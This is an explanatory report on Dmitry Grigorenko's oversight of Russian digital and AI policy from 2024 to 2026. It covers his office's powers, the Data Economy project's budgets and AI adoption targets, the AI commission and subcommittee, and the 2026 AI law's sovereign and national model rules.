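# Dmitry Grigorenko's oversight of Russian digital and AI policy, 2024 to 2026

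## Grigorenko's office and powers, May 2024 to October 2026

Dmitry Grigorenko oversaw the Russian government's digital policy, including its drive to use artificial intelligence (AI), from May 2024 to October 2026. He was a deputy to Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and also chief of the government staff, whose office prepares the government's decisions and checks that ministries carry them out. He had held both posts since January 2020, so he already handled most government decisions when he took on the digital portfolio. President Vladimir Putin dismissed him on 22 October 2026. Eight days later, Mishustin gave the portfolio back to Dmitry Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister who had held it before May 2024.

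Grigorenko began his career in tax administration in 2000 and became deputy head of the Federal Tax Service in October 2013, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Grigorenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024). Российская газета, the government's official newspaper, credits him with large projects to modernise the service (*Экс-вице-премьера Дмитрия Григоренко выдвинули на пост зампреда правления "Сбера"*, 2026). That background probably shaped his approach to digital policy, which he ran largely as a set of administrative programmes. AK&M's *Dmitry Grigorenko* (2026) lists the priorities he announced for 2026, which were the Data Economy project (a federal spending programme that runs to 2030), the finance ministry's main projects, individual ministries' digital programmes, electronic public services, the MAX messenger and the state platform GosTech.

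### What the two posts allowed

A Russian deputy prime minister usually does not run a ministry. The prime minister assigns each deputy a set of policy areas, the ministries and agencies that work in them, and in most cases some national projects, which are multi-year federal spending programmes with set targets. The deputy coordinates the ministries, which their ministers continue to run. Two deputies can oversee the same ministry. From May 2024, Grigorenko oversaw the digital development work of the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (the digital ministry), and Chernyshenko oversaw its mass media work.

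The chief of the government staff deals with every ministry. A detailed list of the duties dates from 30 October 2026, when Mishustin assigned them to Grigorenko's successor, Irina Okladnikova. According to mskagency.ru's *Мишустин утвердил распределение обязанностей между вице-премьерами*, a report by a Moscow news agency, the chief of staff:

- prepares draft government decisions and draft instructions from the prime minister;
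- organises the government's work on bills and plans its agenda;
- monitors whether ministries carry out cabinet decisions, federal laws and the president's orders;
- keeps general control over all the national projects, whichever deputy supervises them;
- deals with both houses of parliament and with the Accounts Chamber, the state auditor.

This is Okladnikova's job description, and Grigorenko's may have differed in places. But she kept an extensive part of his functions, according to *Михаил Мишустин распределил обязанности между вице-премьерами* (2026), a report in the Moscow business daily Коммерсантъ, so the list is a fair guide to what he did. The office's legal basis is Resolution 260, the Правительство Российской Федерации's *О Регламенте Правительства Российской Федерации и Положении об Аппарате Правительства Российской Федерации* (2004), under which the chief of staff also approves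 the instruction on how the office handles documents.

The combination gave Grigorenko influence over ministries outside his portfolio. Tatyana Golikova, another deputy prime minister, oversaw the health ministry, but Grigorenko's staff prepared the government decisions that bound it and then checked whether it had complied. When he wanted ministries to adopt AI, he had a working channel to all of them, which a deputy with only the digital portfolio would have lacked. He also kept two fields from his earlier term, finance and state supervision (which covers inspections by government agencies). All this gave him strong control over procedure and follow-up, though Mishustin still had the final signature on the government's directives.

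### The division of duties of May 2024

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved Grigorenko for a new term on 13 May 2024. Interfax reported that day that he would keep finance, supervision and the government staff, and would add digital development, communications and antimonopoly policy. Mishustin still had to settle the final division of duties after consulting Putin. The division the government published on 20 May gave antimonopoly policy to Alexander Novak, the deputy prime minister for energy, according to Interfax's *Novak to take charge of economic development, investment policy and countersanctions* (2024).

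Chernyshenko lost digital development but kept several responsibilities related to AI. According to the government's statement, as summarised in Interfax's *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies* (2024), he kept support for AI research and development, the training of AI specialists, and higher education and science. He also kept responsibility for the mass media.

It is less clear who oversaw telecommunications, because the English summary gives Chernyshenko "communications and mass media" in one place and "mass communications and mass media" in another. The second, narrower wording is almost certainly right. In October 2026 the technology news site CNews reported in *Российские ИТ и телеком вернулись к прежнему куратору в Правительстве* (2026) that telecoms had gone back to him, which implies that he had given them up.

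This divided AI policy between Chernyshenko, who oversaw research and training, and Grigorenko, who oversaw practical use. The division seems to have lasted. In February 2026 Skoltech, a science and technology university in Moscow, announced that several of its AI researchers had received government letters of appreciation at a ceremony for achievements in the areas Chernyshenko oversaw (Skoltech, 2026).

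Grigorenko's responsibilities grew in steps. Until the end of August 2024, the Ministry of Economic Development had federal responsibility for AI as a "high-tech area", a field that the government develops through agreements of intent with companies. Mishustin moved that responsibility to the digital ministry from 1 September, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024). In December, Mishustin put Grigorenko in charge of six such areas: AI, mobile networks, quantum computing, quantum communications, industrial software and general system software. Grigorenko did not have full control of these six, because First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov coordinated the high-tech areas overall, according to Interfax's *Russian Deputy PM Manturov to oversee matters to develop individual high-tech areas* (2024).

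Grigorenko's main data responsibility was the Data Economy project, which started in 2025. That June he also took on the AI Development Center, a new project office for selecting and spreading AI tools, according to Interfax's *Russia setting up Artificial Intelligence Development Center* (2025).

### Who could decide what

Putin set the policy aims, created coordinating bodies by decree, and appointed and dismissed deputy prime ministers. The national AI plan, the government's plan for adopting AI across sectors, began as a task from him. His staff also had a direct part in AI policy through Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff, who co-chaired the president's AI commission with Grigorenko from February 2026.

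Mishustin decided which deputy oversaw what, and moved AI from one deputy to another in 2024 and again in 2026. The Duma approved his candidates for deputy prime minister. It also passed federal laws, including the 2026 AI law, so Grigorenko could prepare a bill and argue for it but not enact it. Under Grigorenko, Maksut Shadayev headed the digital ministry, the federal body responsible for AI as a high-tech area.

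The regions contributed their views through the State Council, a body in which regional governors meet federal officials. Andrei Vorobyov, the governor of the Moscow Region, chairs its commission on the data economy. At a meeting on 6 February 2026, he said that the commission and the regions should propose successful practices for others to copy, according to the Институт развития информационного общества's *IIS representative participated in a meeting of the State Council Commission* (2026). Grigorenko told the meeting that a large-scale rollout of AI needed the regions, and that the commission could gather their experience and analyse their proposals, according to Business Magazine's *Russian regions to increase exchange of AI implementation experience* (2026). In both accounts, the commission was a source of proposals that others would decide on.

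The commission met again on 24 June in Krasnogorsk, where discussion turned to the federal government's work. Participants heard that the government had begun systematically introducing AI in key sectors that year and had set performance targets for it, according to the Институт развития информационного общества's *IIS leader participated in a meeting of the State Council Commission* (2026).

### The AI subcommittee and the three tiers

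Between those two meetings, Putin and Mishustin reorganised how AI policy was coordinated. Putin acted first, creating a presidential commission on AI on 26 February 2026. According to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, the commission was meant to make state AI policy more effective and to improve cooperation between federal bodies, the Bank of Russia, regional authorities and other organisations.

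According to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026), the AI commission co-chaired by Grigorenko and Oreshkin included the ministers of defence, finance, economic development and digital development, the director of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the presidential aide Alexei Dyumin, the Sberbank chief executive German Gref and the former Yandex executive Tigran Khudaverdyan. Putin also ordered regional leaders to set up their own AI commissions by 1 June.

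The government's own body followed on 6 March, when Mishustin signed directive 435-r, which approved the membership of a Subcommittee on the Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies, with Grigorenko as its head. The law firm KKMP describes the subcommittee in *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation* (2026). Its members included the ministers for industry, education, agriculture, health, economic development, science, energy and digital development. Vorobyov was also a member, which linked the subcommittee to the State Council commission. The finance, justice and defence ministries, the FSB and the Moscow city government sent representatives.

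KKMP calls the result a three-tier system:

| Tier | Body | Who led it | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Commission on AI development | Grigorenko and Oreshkin | Coordinating federal bodies, the central bank and regions; analysing risks and threats from AI |
| Government | AI subcommittee | Grigorenko | Choosing priority areas for AI, setting criteria for Russian models, planning data centres and state support |
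| Regions | Interagency task forces | Heads of regions | Coordinating the use of AI locally and sending proposals to the federal level |

The March directive put the system in place on paper, but the regions were still forming their task forces. The federal commission and subcommittee overlapped because both had to coordinate federal agencies. KKMP distinguishes them by calling the commission the "unified headquarters" and describing the subcommittee's work as operational and applied. Their mandates also differ on risk. Meduza reports that the commission was to analyse "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate measures against them. The tasks KKMP lists for the subcommittee all concern adoption and support for the industry.

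Grigorenko was the only person with a leading role in both the subcommittee and the presidential commission. In the subcommittee he led ministers whose compliance with government decisions his staff already monitored. He shared the chair of the commission with an official of Putin's, and its other members included the heads of the defence ministry and the FSB, over which no deputy prime minister has much authority. His position was therefore strongest on the civilian use of AI, in fields such as health, schools, farming and public administration.

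### Departure and succession

On 19 October 2026 Mishustin gave Putin a list of personnel changes under which Okladnikova, then a deputy finance minister, would replace Grigorenko. Mishustin's spokesman, Boris Belyakov, said that Grigorenko had himself asked to move to other work and that Putin and Mishustin supported the request. Belyakov also called Grigorenko a professional and an effective manager, according to Коммерсантъ's *Вице-премьер Григоренко сам попросил о переходе на другую работу* (2026). The reported statement does not include a reason for the request.

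Putin dismissed Grigorenko and appointed Okladnikova by decree on 22 October, as reported in Коммерсантъ's *Путин снял Дмитрия Григоренко с поста вице-премьера — главы аппарата кабмина* (2026). The sentence of the decree quoted in РИА Новости's *Путин освободил Григоренко от должности вице-премьера* (2026) releases him from the combined post without explanation. The only official reason given for his departure is his own request.

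The same day, the press service of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said that its supervisory board would consider Grigorenko for deputy chairman of the management board, Российская газета reported. The board approved the candidacy, which Gref had proposed, and was to ask the Bank of Russia for its consent, according to Коммерсантъ's *Набсовет Сбербанка одобрил назначение Дмитрия Григоренко зампредом правления* (2026), published on 11 November. The job would include the bank's relations with the federal government and regional authorities, particularly on digitalisation and the use of AI in the public sector, the policy he had just been running.

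Mishustin divided Grigorenko's duties among three deputies on 30 October:

| Field | May 2024 to October 2026 | From 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Grigorenko | Okladnikova |
| State inspections | Grigorenko | Okladnikova |
| Finance | Grigorenko | Anton Siluanov, also finance minister |
| Digital development, telecoms, Data Economy project | Grigorenko | Chernyshenko |
| Putting AI to use | Grigorenko | Chernyshenko |
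| AI research and training | Chernyshenko | Chernyshenko |

Chernyshenko's new remit covers state policy on the adoption, development and use of AI. It also covers the digital transformation of public administration, except the digital side of inspections (Мамров 2026, *Чернышенко расширил полномочия и будет курировать цифровизацию России*). He keeps his earlier duties, so one deputy prime minister now oversees both AI research and AI adoption. He did not receive the government staff, so to get a reluctant ministry to adopt AI, he has to rely on his standing as a deputy prime minister and on Okladnikova's office, whereas Grigorenko could use his own office.

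## The Data Economy project and the drive to put AI to use

The Data Economy project began on 1 January 2025 and runs to the end of 2030. It replaced the Digital Economy programme. AI is one of its nine federal projects, which are smaller programmes with their own budgets. The other eight cover internet access, digital platforms for social services, digital public administration, Russian software, applied research, cybersecurity, training and state statistics.

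Grigorenko described the AI federal project as a key element of the Data Economy project, Interfax reported. According to *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025), a memo by the consultancy Kesarev, the AI project emphasizes training people and gradually bringing AI into public administration and industry, in line with a national AI strategy that also runs to 2030.

### Money and targets

The government has planned the project's federal funding in two successive three-year budgets. The newer figures come from the finance ministry's guide to the draft budget, *Бюджет для граждан 2026–2028* (Минфин России, 2025).

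| Year | Budget for 2025–2027, bn roubles | Draft budget for 2026–2028, bn roubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 136.2 | – |
| 2026 | 162.0 | 155.3 |
| 2027 | 167.3 | 168.9 |
| 2028 | – | 183.7 |

The second budget reduced the 2026 figure by about 4% and left the 2027 figure almost unchanged. The 2026 sum is 2.3% of planned spending on all national projects. The finance ministry's table gives only one total for each national project, so it does not show the share for AI.

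The new project started with less money than the old one. Digital Economy spent 145.7 billion roubles in 2024, according to КОРУС Консалтинг's *"Цифровая экономика" в декабре 2024 г. добрала 35% недостающих расходов* (2025). The 2025 plan for Data Economy was 9.5 billion lower. The 2026 draft was higher than the 2024 spending, but by less than the inflation the finance ministry expected over the two years. The comparison is rough because the two programmes differ in scope.

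A larger change came in November 2025, when the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, presented amendments that gave the project 44.6 billion roubles for communication and broadcasting satellites, as reported in www1.ru's *Минфин внёс поправки в проект федерального бюджета на 2026 год* (2025). This was about 9% of the three-year total, and none of it was for AI. Slides from the conference session *Архитекторы экономики данных* (2025) put the whole project at 1 trillion roubles. That is a round number, not an official budget line, but it fits the yearly figures, which total about 690 billion for 2025 to 2028, including the satellite money.

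The 2030 goals mostly concern connections, software and online services:

| Indicator | 2025 plan | 2026 plan | 2027 plan | 2030 goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with access to high-speed broadband | 93.7% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 97% |
| Russian software in state bodies and state-controlled companies | 74% | 77% | 81% | 95% |
| Major public services available online | 96% | 97% | 97.5% | 99% |
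| Online services provided proactively or at the moment of application | 14 | 25 | 51 | 100 |

The government also wants investment in Russian IT to grow twice as fast as GDP. Another goal is "digital maturity" in public administration and key sectors, which includes faster AI adoption but mainly means automating transactions on shared platforms. A ministry could do well on every line of the table without using any AI, so Grigorenko needed separate targets to know whether ministries were adopting it.

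### Grigorenko's case for state-led adoption

In June 2026 Grigorenko said that the government's main task was to stop discussing how good AI was and start using it, including in industrial processes. *Григоренко назвал внедрение ИИ приоритетной задачей* (2026), a report by the state news service Вести, quotes him as arguing that AI raises productivity and that countries were already competing to adopt it. In construction, for example, he said AI made buildings cheaper and quicker to finish. In October he called AI a tool the state could use to speed up the economy and multiply productivity, according to ПРАЙМ's *Вице-премьер Григоренко назвал ИИ инструментом для улучшения экономики* (2026).

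Companies have their own reasons to buy a tool that cuts costs, so this argument for using AI does not explain why the state should lead. Grigorenko justified a central role by the need for coordination. His office told Interfax in June 2025 that every federal body and every region had written its own digital programme with its own AI tasks, and that someone had to bring the results together. He also wanted everyone in Russia to benefit from results that only some places had achieved.

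This argument is reasonable for public services, because a region that has paid for a working tool has little reason to adapt it for its neighbours, and a central office can do that. The argument is weaker for private industry, which is spending heavily without being told to. Вести's *Григоренко заявил, что нацплан по внедрению ИИ примут до конца месяца* (2026) mentions a forecast that large companies' spending on AI could double to 357 billion roubles in 2027. That is more than twice the Data Economy project's entire budget for that year.

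AI adoption was probably slow outside industry's largest companies. Researchers at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, wrote in *Экономический эффект от внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2025) that only a relatively small share of firms were using AI successfully. They expected mass adoption by 2035, five years after the Data Economy project ends. The government's forecast was much more optimistic. In May 2024 Chernyshenko said that AI had already had an economic effect of more than 1 trillion roubles, and that this would exceed 11 trillion by 2030, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*. The effect seems unlikely to grow elevenfold by 2030 if most firms adopt AI only after that.

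### How the AI Development Center would spread tools

The government set up the AI Development Center inside its Analytical Center to handle the copying of AI tools. A draft decree of May 2025 tasked it with systematising best practice, supporting developers and developing computing power, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence will appear in the Russian government* (2025). Grigorenko's office gave a somewhat different list in June, which left out computing power and included selecting and copying tools, expert support, AI security rules, international cooperation, and coordinating agencies, regions and businesses. The AI subcommittee later became responsible for planning data centres.

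Grigorenko had described the idea of standard tools at a State Council commission meeting, which Цифровая экономика's *В России разрабатывают платформу типовых ИИ-решений для внедрения в региональное управление* (2025) covers. Together with the Center's tasks and his later remarks to the commission, it gives this sequence:

1. Regions tell the State Council commission which AI tools they use and where the effect is greatest, according to Business Magazine.
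2. The Center selects tools that have proved both effective and safe.
3. Developers rework the best ones into standard versions that can each do several jobs. A standard tool for remote monitoring, for example, could detect illegal sites and also check the condition of legal ones.
4. Regions that already have results advise the regions that install the standard versions, and the Center provides guidance on methods.

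Standardising is probably the hardest part. A tool built for one region's data and databases may work badly in another, and someone has to pay to adapt and maintain it. The regional examples from the commission meeting give little evidence on this point.

The clearest practical result came from Sakhalin, in the far east, where drones photographed more than 400 square kilometres and an AI assistant found 2,000 to 3,000 illegal rubbish dumps a year. Complaints from residents almost stopped, but only because the local authorities also cleared the dumps quickly.

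Kaluga, south-west of Moscow, had connected its hospitals to MosMedAI, a platform that analyses medical scans, and had sent it more than 3,000 studies. This was close to what Grigorenko wanted, since the region was using a shared service instead of building its own. But doctors still read every scan themselves and treated the AI's result as an additional opinion. This is sensible for safety, but it means the number of scans does not measure time saved.

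Governor Andrei Vorobyov of the Moscow Region said that a new service, ВсеСети, would shorten the approval of construction documents from 12 months to at most 14 days. The service would notify all the utility companies electronically at the same time. Ordinary software can do this, so the example may not involve AI.

In Tatarstan, an AI service called GosPrompt helps 4,000 civil servants and teachers with routine tasks, according to digital.tatarstan.ru's *"Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" National project implemented in Tatarstan*. That figure doesn't measure how much work the service saves them.

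### The adoption targets of 2026

In 2026 the government began setting numerical targets for AI adoption. Grigorenko said in June that there were nearly 200 for that year, covering 13 sectors and 20 federal bodies, or about ten for each body. Also according to the account by the Институт развития информационного общества, each agency entered data on every milestone into a federal information system. The Analytical Center then verified the data together with a state centre of expertise on information systems.

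This was an improvement on counting pilot projects, and it suited Grigorenko, whose staff already monitored the ministries. A clear weakness was that neither the ministries nor the Analytical Center had much reason to look for failures. The ministries reported on themselves, and the Analytical Center, which checked their reports, also housed the AI Development Center, whose job was to spread the tools.

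The institute's account contains only totals, not individual targets, the ministries responsible for them or their results. An outsider therefore cannot use it to check whether, say, the health ministry was on track to meet its targets.

In 2025, 8,500 students graduated from university in AI specialities, 20% more than planned, according to the government's press service, as reported in Парламентская газета's *Кабмин подготовил проект плана по внедрению искусственного интеллекта* (2026). This implies a target of about 7,100. Higher education was Chernyshenko's responsibility, so the credit is more his than Grigorenko's. The figure does not show how many of the graduates found work in AI or stayed in Russia, or how many hospitals or factories use the technology.

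### Testing the claims of success

Grigorenko made his strongest claim about his own office. On 7 October 2026 he told a digital ministry forum that AI had greatly increased the efficiency of the government staff, who had begun using it a year earlier and had since created more than 40 AI services. CNews's report, *Дмитрий Григоренко: Из-за внедрения ИИ эффективность работы аппарата Правительства показала двузначный рост* (2026), describes the increase in two incompatible ways, unless they refer to different measures. The headline has "double-digit growth", which would normally mean 10% to 99%, while the article has efficiency rising "в разы", or several times over.

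CNews presents the figure as Grigorenko's own assessment of the office he heads. The gains were in speed and labour, so a full test would also count the errors staff had to correct and compare the quality of documents before and after. A presidential academy's index of how federal agencies use AI, *Индекс зрелости искусственного интеллекта федеральных органов исполнительной власти Российской Федерации* (2024), may provide an outside baseline, but the academy took its measurements before Grigorenko's staff began using the new services.

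In September 2025 the government said that an AI model could predict the risk of missing national project targets with more than 96% accuracy, according to www1.ru's *Russian Government Implements AI in National Project Management System* (2025). This figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often ministries miss their targets. If they meet 95% of them, a program that always predicts success will be right 95% of the time.

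Grigorenko said in June that the IT industry's revenue grew by 14% in 2025. The account of his speech gives no source for the figure, which is probably nominal. The finance ministry estimated inflation at 6.8% that year, so real growth would be about 7%, which is still good in an economy the ministry expected to grow by 1%. But the figure covers all of IT, and companies replacing foreign software would raise it even if nobody adopted AI.

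The claim about users is the weakest. In April 2026 Grigorenko said that more than 20 million people in Russia used AI services, citing estimates by major companies, according to TASS. He did not name the companies or explain what counted as use, so the total may include people who tried a chatbot only once, as well as users of foreign services. In September, according to a Вести headline, he said that more than half of Russians used domestic AI models, which would be over 70 million people in a country of about 146 million. Usage is unlikely to have more than tripled in under six months, so the two figures are almost certainly based on different definitions.

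### Catching up under sanctions

According to Kesarev's memo, however, Russia does not present itself as a world leader in AI, as the United States and China do, and the AI federal project's targets assume "catch-up development". Kesarev adds that in practice the targets are also a response to obstacles that have grown since February 2022: sanctions, export restrictions, a sharp fall in venture investment, the restructuring of large technology companies and the emigration of skilled staff. The memo has no figures for these, so it is better evidence that the obstacles exist than of how large they are.

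Export restrictions matter most for computing power. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a large model, and Western export rules bar the leading suppliers from selling them to Russia. Grigorenko's programme was less exposed than an attempt to build the world's best models would have been, because running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one, though a service for millions of people still needs many chips. Existing capacity was also at risk. In early October 2026 the technology company Yandex was restoring a data centre after attacks, according to a headline published alongside Ведомости's *Григоренко: нацплан по внедрению ИИ в России примут до конца месяца* (2026).

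The drop in venture capital hurts start-ups, but large companies are forecast to increase their spending rapidly. If both are right, Russian AI will depend increasingly on a few big firms and the state. On staffing, the government can point to its 8,500 graduates and to Топ-ИИ, an advanced training programme with almost 9,500 students at 22 universities. These figures don't subtract experienced people who leave the country, and their loss could outweigh the gains for some years because a new graduate cannot replace someone who has already built large models.

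Mishustin replied for the government in November 2026 that Russia had the entire technological chain needed to create its own world-class models, as reported in Вести's *В России подготовили национальный план по внедрению искусственного интеллекта* (2026). This may be true in the sense that some Russian organisation works on each stage, but it does not address the point about scale, because a country can cover every stage and still have too few chips to compete.

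### The National AI plan

Mishustin told a strategy session on 24 November 2026 that a draft of the National AI plan was ready, according to РИА Новости's *В России подготовили проект национального плана внедрения ИИ в экономику* (2026). The government had not adopted the plan by that date.

In his 8 October interview, Grigorenko said he was counting on adoption within the next month, which Vesti and Vedomosti both reported as "by the end of the month". The government missed both dates. Grigorenko left office on 22 October, though the official statements do not link the delay to his departure.

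The plan would extend the 2026 system of targets to 2030. On 30 September the AI subcommittee considered more than 170 indicators for 2027 to 2030, covering 16 sectors and 32 agencies, according to Российская газета's *Григоренко: Национальный план по ИИ задает подход к внедрению технологии в РФ* (2026). There were slightly fewer targets than in the June figures, but they covered more sectors and agencies. Each indicator has a target value and someone responsible for reaching it. Further indicators would track the spread of AI in each sector and nationwide.

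The draft also listed rules and procedures to change, including those on access to data, developers' working conditions and infrastructure, and had a section on support for companies that develop or adopt AI. By November the government was also emphasising AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Парламентская газета reported that the digital ministry was testing Russian agents that help officials analyse laws and other documents.

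Grigorenko said in October that many of the measures had in effect already begun, so the delay did not stop the work. The delay mattered more for budgeting, because the government was already basing its budgets on the plan. Grigorenko had wanted it adopted before the end of 2026 for that reason, but in late November ministries still had no approved targets for a programme due to start in January.

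## How far to regulate AI: from delay in 2025 to the law of July 2026

Grigorenko opposed an AI law at the start of 2025 and was promoting one by the middle of 2026. In February 2025 he said the government did not think it was time to start regulating the development and use of AI. The www1.ru headline on his remark said Russia was postponing regulation for two years, but the quoted remark contains no time limit and the article gives no source for the figure, so there is no good reason to treat it as Grigorenko's promise. The two-year figure also turned out to be wrong, because the digital ministry published a draft law 13 months after his remark.

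Some members of the State Duma wanted to move faster. In April 2025 they were discussing a draft that would ban AI systems with an "unacceptable level of risk" and make developers liable for harm, according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025). Other deputies proposed treating the use of AI in a crime as an aggravating circumstance, which can lead to a harsher sentence. The government called that premature in May 2025, www1.ru reported, but nine months later Grigorenko's office was suggesting the same measure.

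His office announced the change of course in February 2026, when the government began drafting a framework law. According to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026), the government planned to restrict AI mainly in health care, education, the courts and public safety, where mistakes can do the most damage. Businesses would have no new obligations unless they ran critical infrastructure. The government also wanted to reconcile the existing AI bills, some of which contradicted each other. Reconciling them was probably a large part of the motive, since a government bill would give Grigorenko control of a debate that deputies had been leading.

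On 8 April 2026, according to TASS, Grigorenko said that every technology emerges outside established rules, that the state should introduce rules when they are needed, and that the moment for "certain rules" had come. In 2025 the government had warned against regulating too late as well as too early, so his change of position didn't contradict that warning. In the remarks quoted, he didn't explain what had made rules necessary in the intervening 14 months.

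### The March draft and the objections of business

The digital ministry published its draft on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April. It was much broader than the February announcement had suggested. According to KKMP, it covered AI in general, except for uses in defence, state security, law enforcement and emergency prevention. It set duties for developers, AI system operators, AI service owners and users. It also had three categories of approved model: sovereign, national and "trusted".

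Companies objected most to the conditions an AI model had to meet to count as sovereign or national. Only Russian citizens and companies could develop such a model, and they had to do so entirely in Russia, using only training datasets that Russians had compiled there. The oil company Rosneft, the electricity grid company Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, the online retailer Wildberries, the advertising company Russ and several industry associations opposed these rules, according to SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит "Сбер", под национальную — "Яндекс"* (2026). They warned that the rules would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20–40% and double the time it takes to bring new products to market.

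Those numbers came from companies that wanted the rules removed, and SecurityLab's report does not explain how they calculated them. The companies' argument about data is more convincing. Developers everywhere train on huge collections of text, much of it in English, and there is not enough openly available Russian text to replace it. A model restricted to Russian data would therefore probably be less useful to the state bodies using it. Companies also said that every Russian model relied on foreign components or open datasets, so no existing model could meet the conditions.

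In some cases the draft law would have let customers refuse to deal with AI and required companies to offer them another way to get the service. BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, points out that this would be expensive for banks, telecoms operators and online shops that had already cut their human customer service. The firm also expected the localisation rules to concentrate the market around a few large companies. The presidential council on civil legislation said that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

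### From the March draft to the signed law

The government made concessions in two stages. In May it dropped the restrictions on training data and the requirement that developers be Russian citizens, according to *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (Soluyanov, 2026). In June it rewrote the bill, cutting it from 21 articles to 13 and changing the title from the "fundamentals of state regulation" of AI to "support for the development" of AI. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that Grigorenko presented the new text as based on proposals from business.

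The table compares the versions, using the accounts by KKMP, BGP Litigation, Soluyanov and Denuo.

| Issue | Draft of 18 March | May revision | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model categories | Sovereign and national, with identical conditions, plus trusted | All three kept, but national models may use open-source software | Sovereign and national, with different conditions |
| Training data | Only datasets compiled in Russia by Russians, for sovereign and national models | Any available dataset | No limit on origin; access to state data for sovereign and national models |
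| Copyright | Any developer may train on works that are public or lawfully obtained | No change reported | A similar exemption, but only for sovereign and national models |
| High-risk uses | Only trusted models in state information systems and important state-owned infrastructure; new rights for citizens | Trusted status still required, but open to foreign systems | Government may reserve uses for sovereign and national models; no new rights for citizens |
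| Liability | Developers, operators and service owners liable if they knew or should have known of a possible illegal result | No change reported | No detailed division of liability |

The signed law covers only large foundation models. It defines these as programs that perform intellectual tasks at a human level or better, serve as a basis for other software, can do many different tasks and have at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, Sberbank's GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. The parameter threshold is low for a chatbot, and Denuo notes that businesses already use models with 3 billion or more parameters.

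The law does not cover specialised AI, including most computer vision. That probably excludes many of the systems Grigorenko was encouraging the regions to copy, such as Sakhalin's system for finding rubbish dumps in drone photographs. In February his office had proposed regulating AI by where it is used. The final law instead regulates it by the model's size and origin, so it sets no requirements for a small program that helps a court or hospital make decisions.

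On 22 June, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the government had postponed the copyright issue, but the bill that reached the Duma three days later contained a copyright exemption for AI training, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation. Developers may analyse a protected work and copy it briefly into computer memory if they obtained it lawfully, or if it is public and has no technical barrier such as a paywall. The law does not require payment. Developers still need a legal basis for using personal data.

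BFM.ru's *Креативная индустрия России недовольна законопроектом о регулировании ИИ* (2026) reported that musicians, record labels and book publishers had asked for payment. Rights holders also warned that free use would give the technology giants a market advantage, according to Ведомости. Restricting the exemption to sovereign and national models increased that advantage in one respect. A large developer that expects to get either status can train on public works without paying, while a small one that cannot meet the conditions may have to negotiate with each rights holder.

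### What sovereign and national status bring

According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, both statuses have three conditions in common:

- The developer is a Russian company in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship controls more than half the votes.
- The model answers users' requests and stores data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian companies.
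- The model has passed a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure that the government has to write.

The developer of a sovereign model must also do all the development work itself and be able to repeat the whole process, including the training. A national model can include foreign components, even another company's large model, if they have an open-source licence. The Russian developer must still determine and modify the model's essential characteristics, such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters. The government will decide which characteristics count as essential.

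The benefits are mostly the same for both. Developers can receive financial help, property, guarantees and information from the state, and train on data from government systems. They also get the copyright exemption and access to any field the government reserves for domestic models. In August 2026 the government was planning easier terms for leasing data centres, simpler paperwork and common tests for models, according to Известия's *Промпт перемен* (2026). Sovereign status could become more valuable, because the government may reserve some uses for sovereign models alone.

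SecurityLab, citing sources of the business news outlet RBC, reported that Sberbank's model met the criteria for sovereign status and Yandex's for national status. This seems to conflict with the companies' earlier statement that Russia had no fully sovereign models, probably because the criteria had changed. A sovereign model no longer has to use only Russian data.

### A Russian model built on foreign weights

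Suppose a company in Kazan downloads the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights (trained parameters) are free to use. The company trains it further on Russian legal texts and sells it to regional governments as an assistant.

1. The model is a large foundation model, because it has more than 1 billion parameters and can do many tasks.
2. The company counts as a developer. Pepeliaev Group explains that modifying an existing model is enough.
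3. The model cannot be sovereign. The company did not carry out the original training and cannot repeat it, since it has neither the Chinese developer's data nor its full training process.
4. The model could be national if the licence of that version of Qwen qualifies as open-source. Denuo names Qwen and DeepSeek as the kind of models that Russian businesses build on.
5. The company must then meet the conditions on ownership, data centres and values.

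The main uncertainty is how much of a foreign model a company must change for it to count as a national model. Further training changes a model's parameters but usually not its structure. If the government requires the developer of a national model to have designed its structure, many adapted models will not qualify. If further training is enough, many foreign models with fairly small Russian modifications could qualify, which would help companies but do little for technological independence.

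Under the March draft, this model could not have qualified for either status, because its original developers were not Russian and trained it outside Russia. Under the signed law, the company can still sell it without a status, but not for uses the government has reserved.

### The case for stricter protection of citizens

Business got most of what it wanted, but the law lost the March draft's provisions for citizens. The draft would have required companies to tell customers when AI was making decisions without a human. People could have appealed against decisions that state bodies made with AI, and claimed compensation for harm from its unlawful use. BGP Litigation also lists rights to an explanation and to human review. The digital ministry removed the user rights and the operators' testing duties on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

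Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the information security group InfoWatch, was the best-known critic of the revised bill. She and other critics argued that it did not protect citizens' rights, left key terms unexplained and could entrench the largest companies, according to BFM.ru's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026). Some in the industry agreed that parts of the bill were questionable but preferred it to the previous version.

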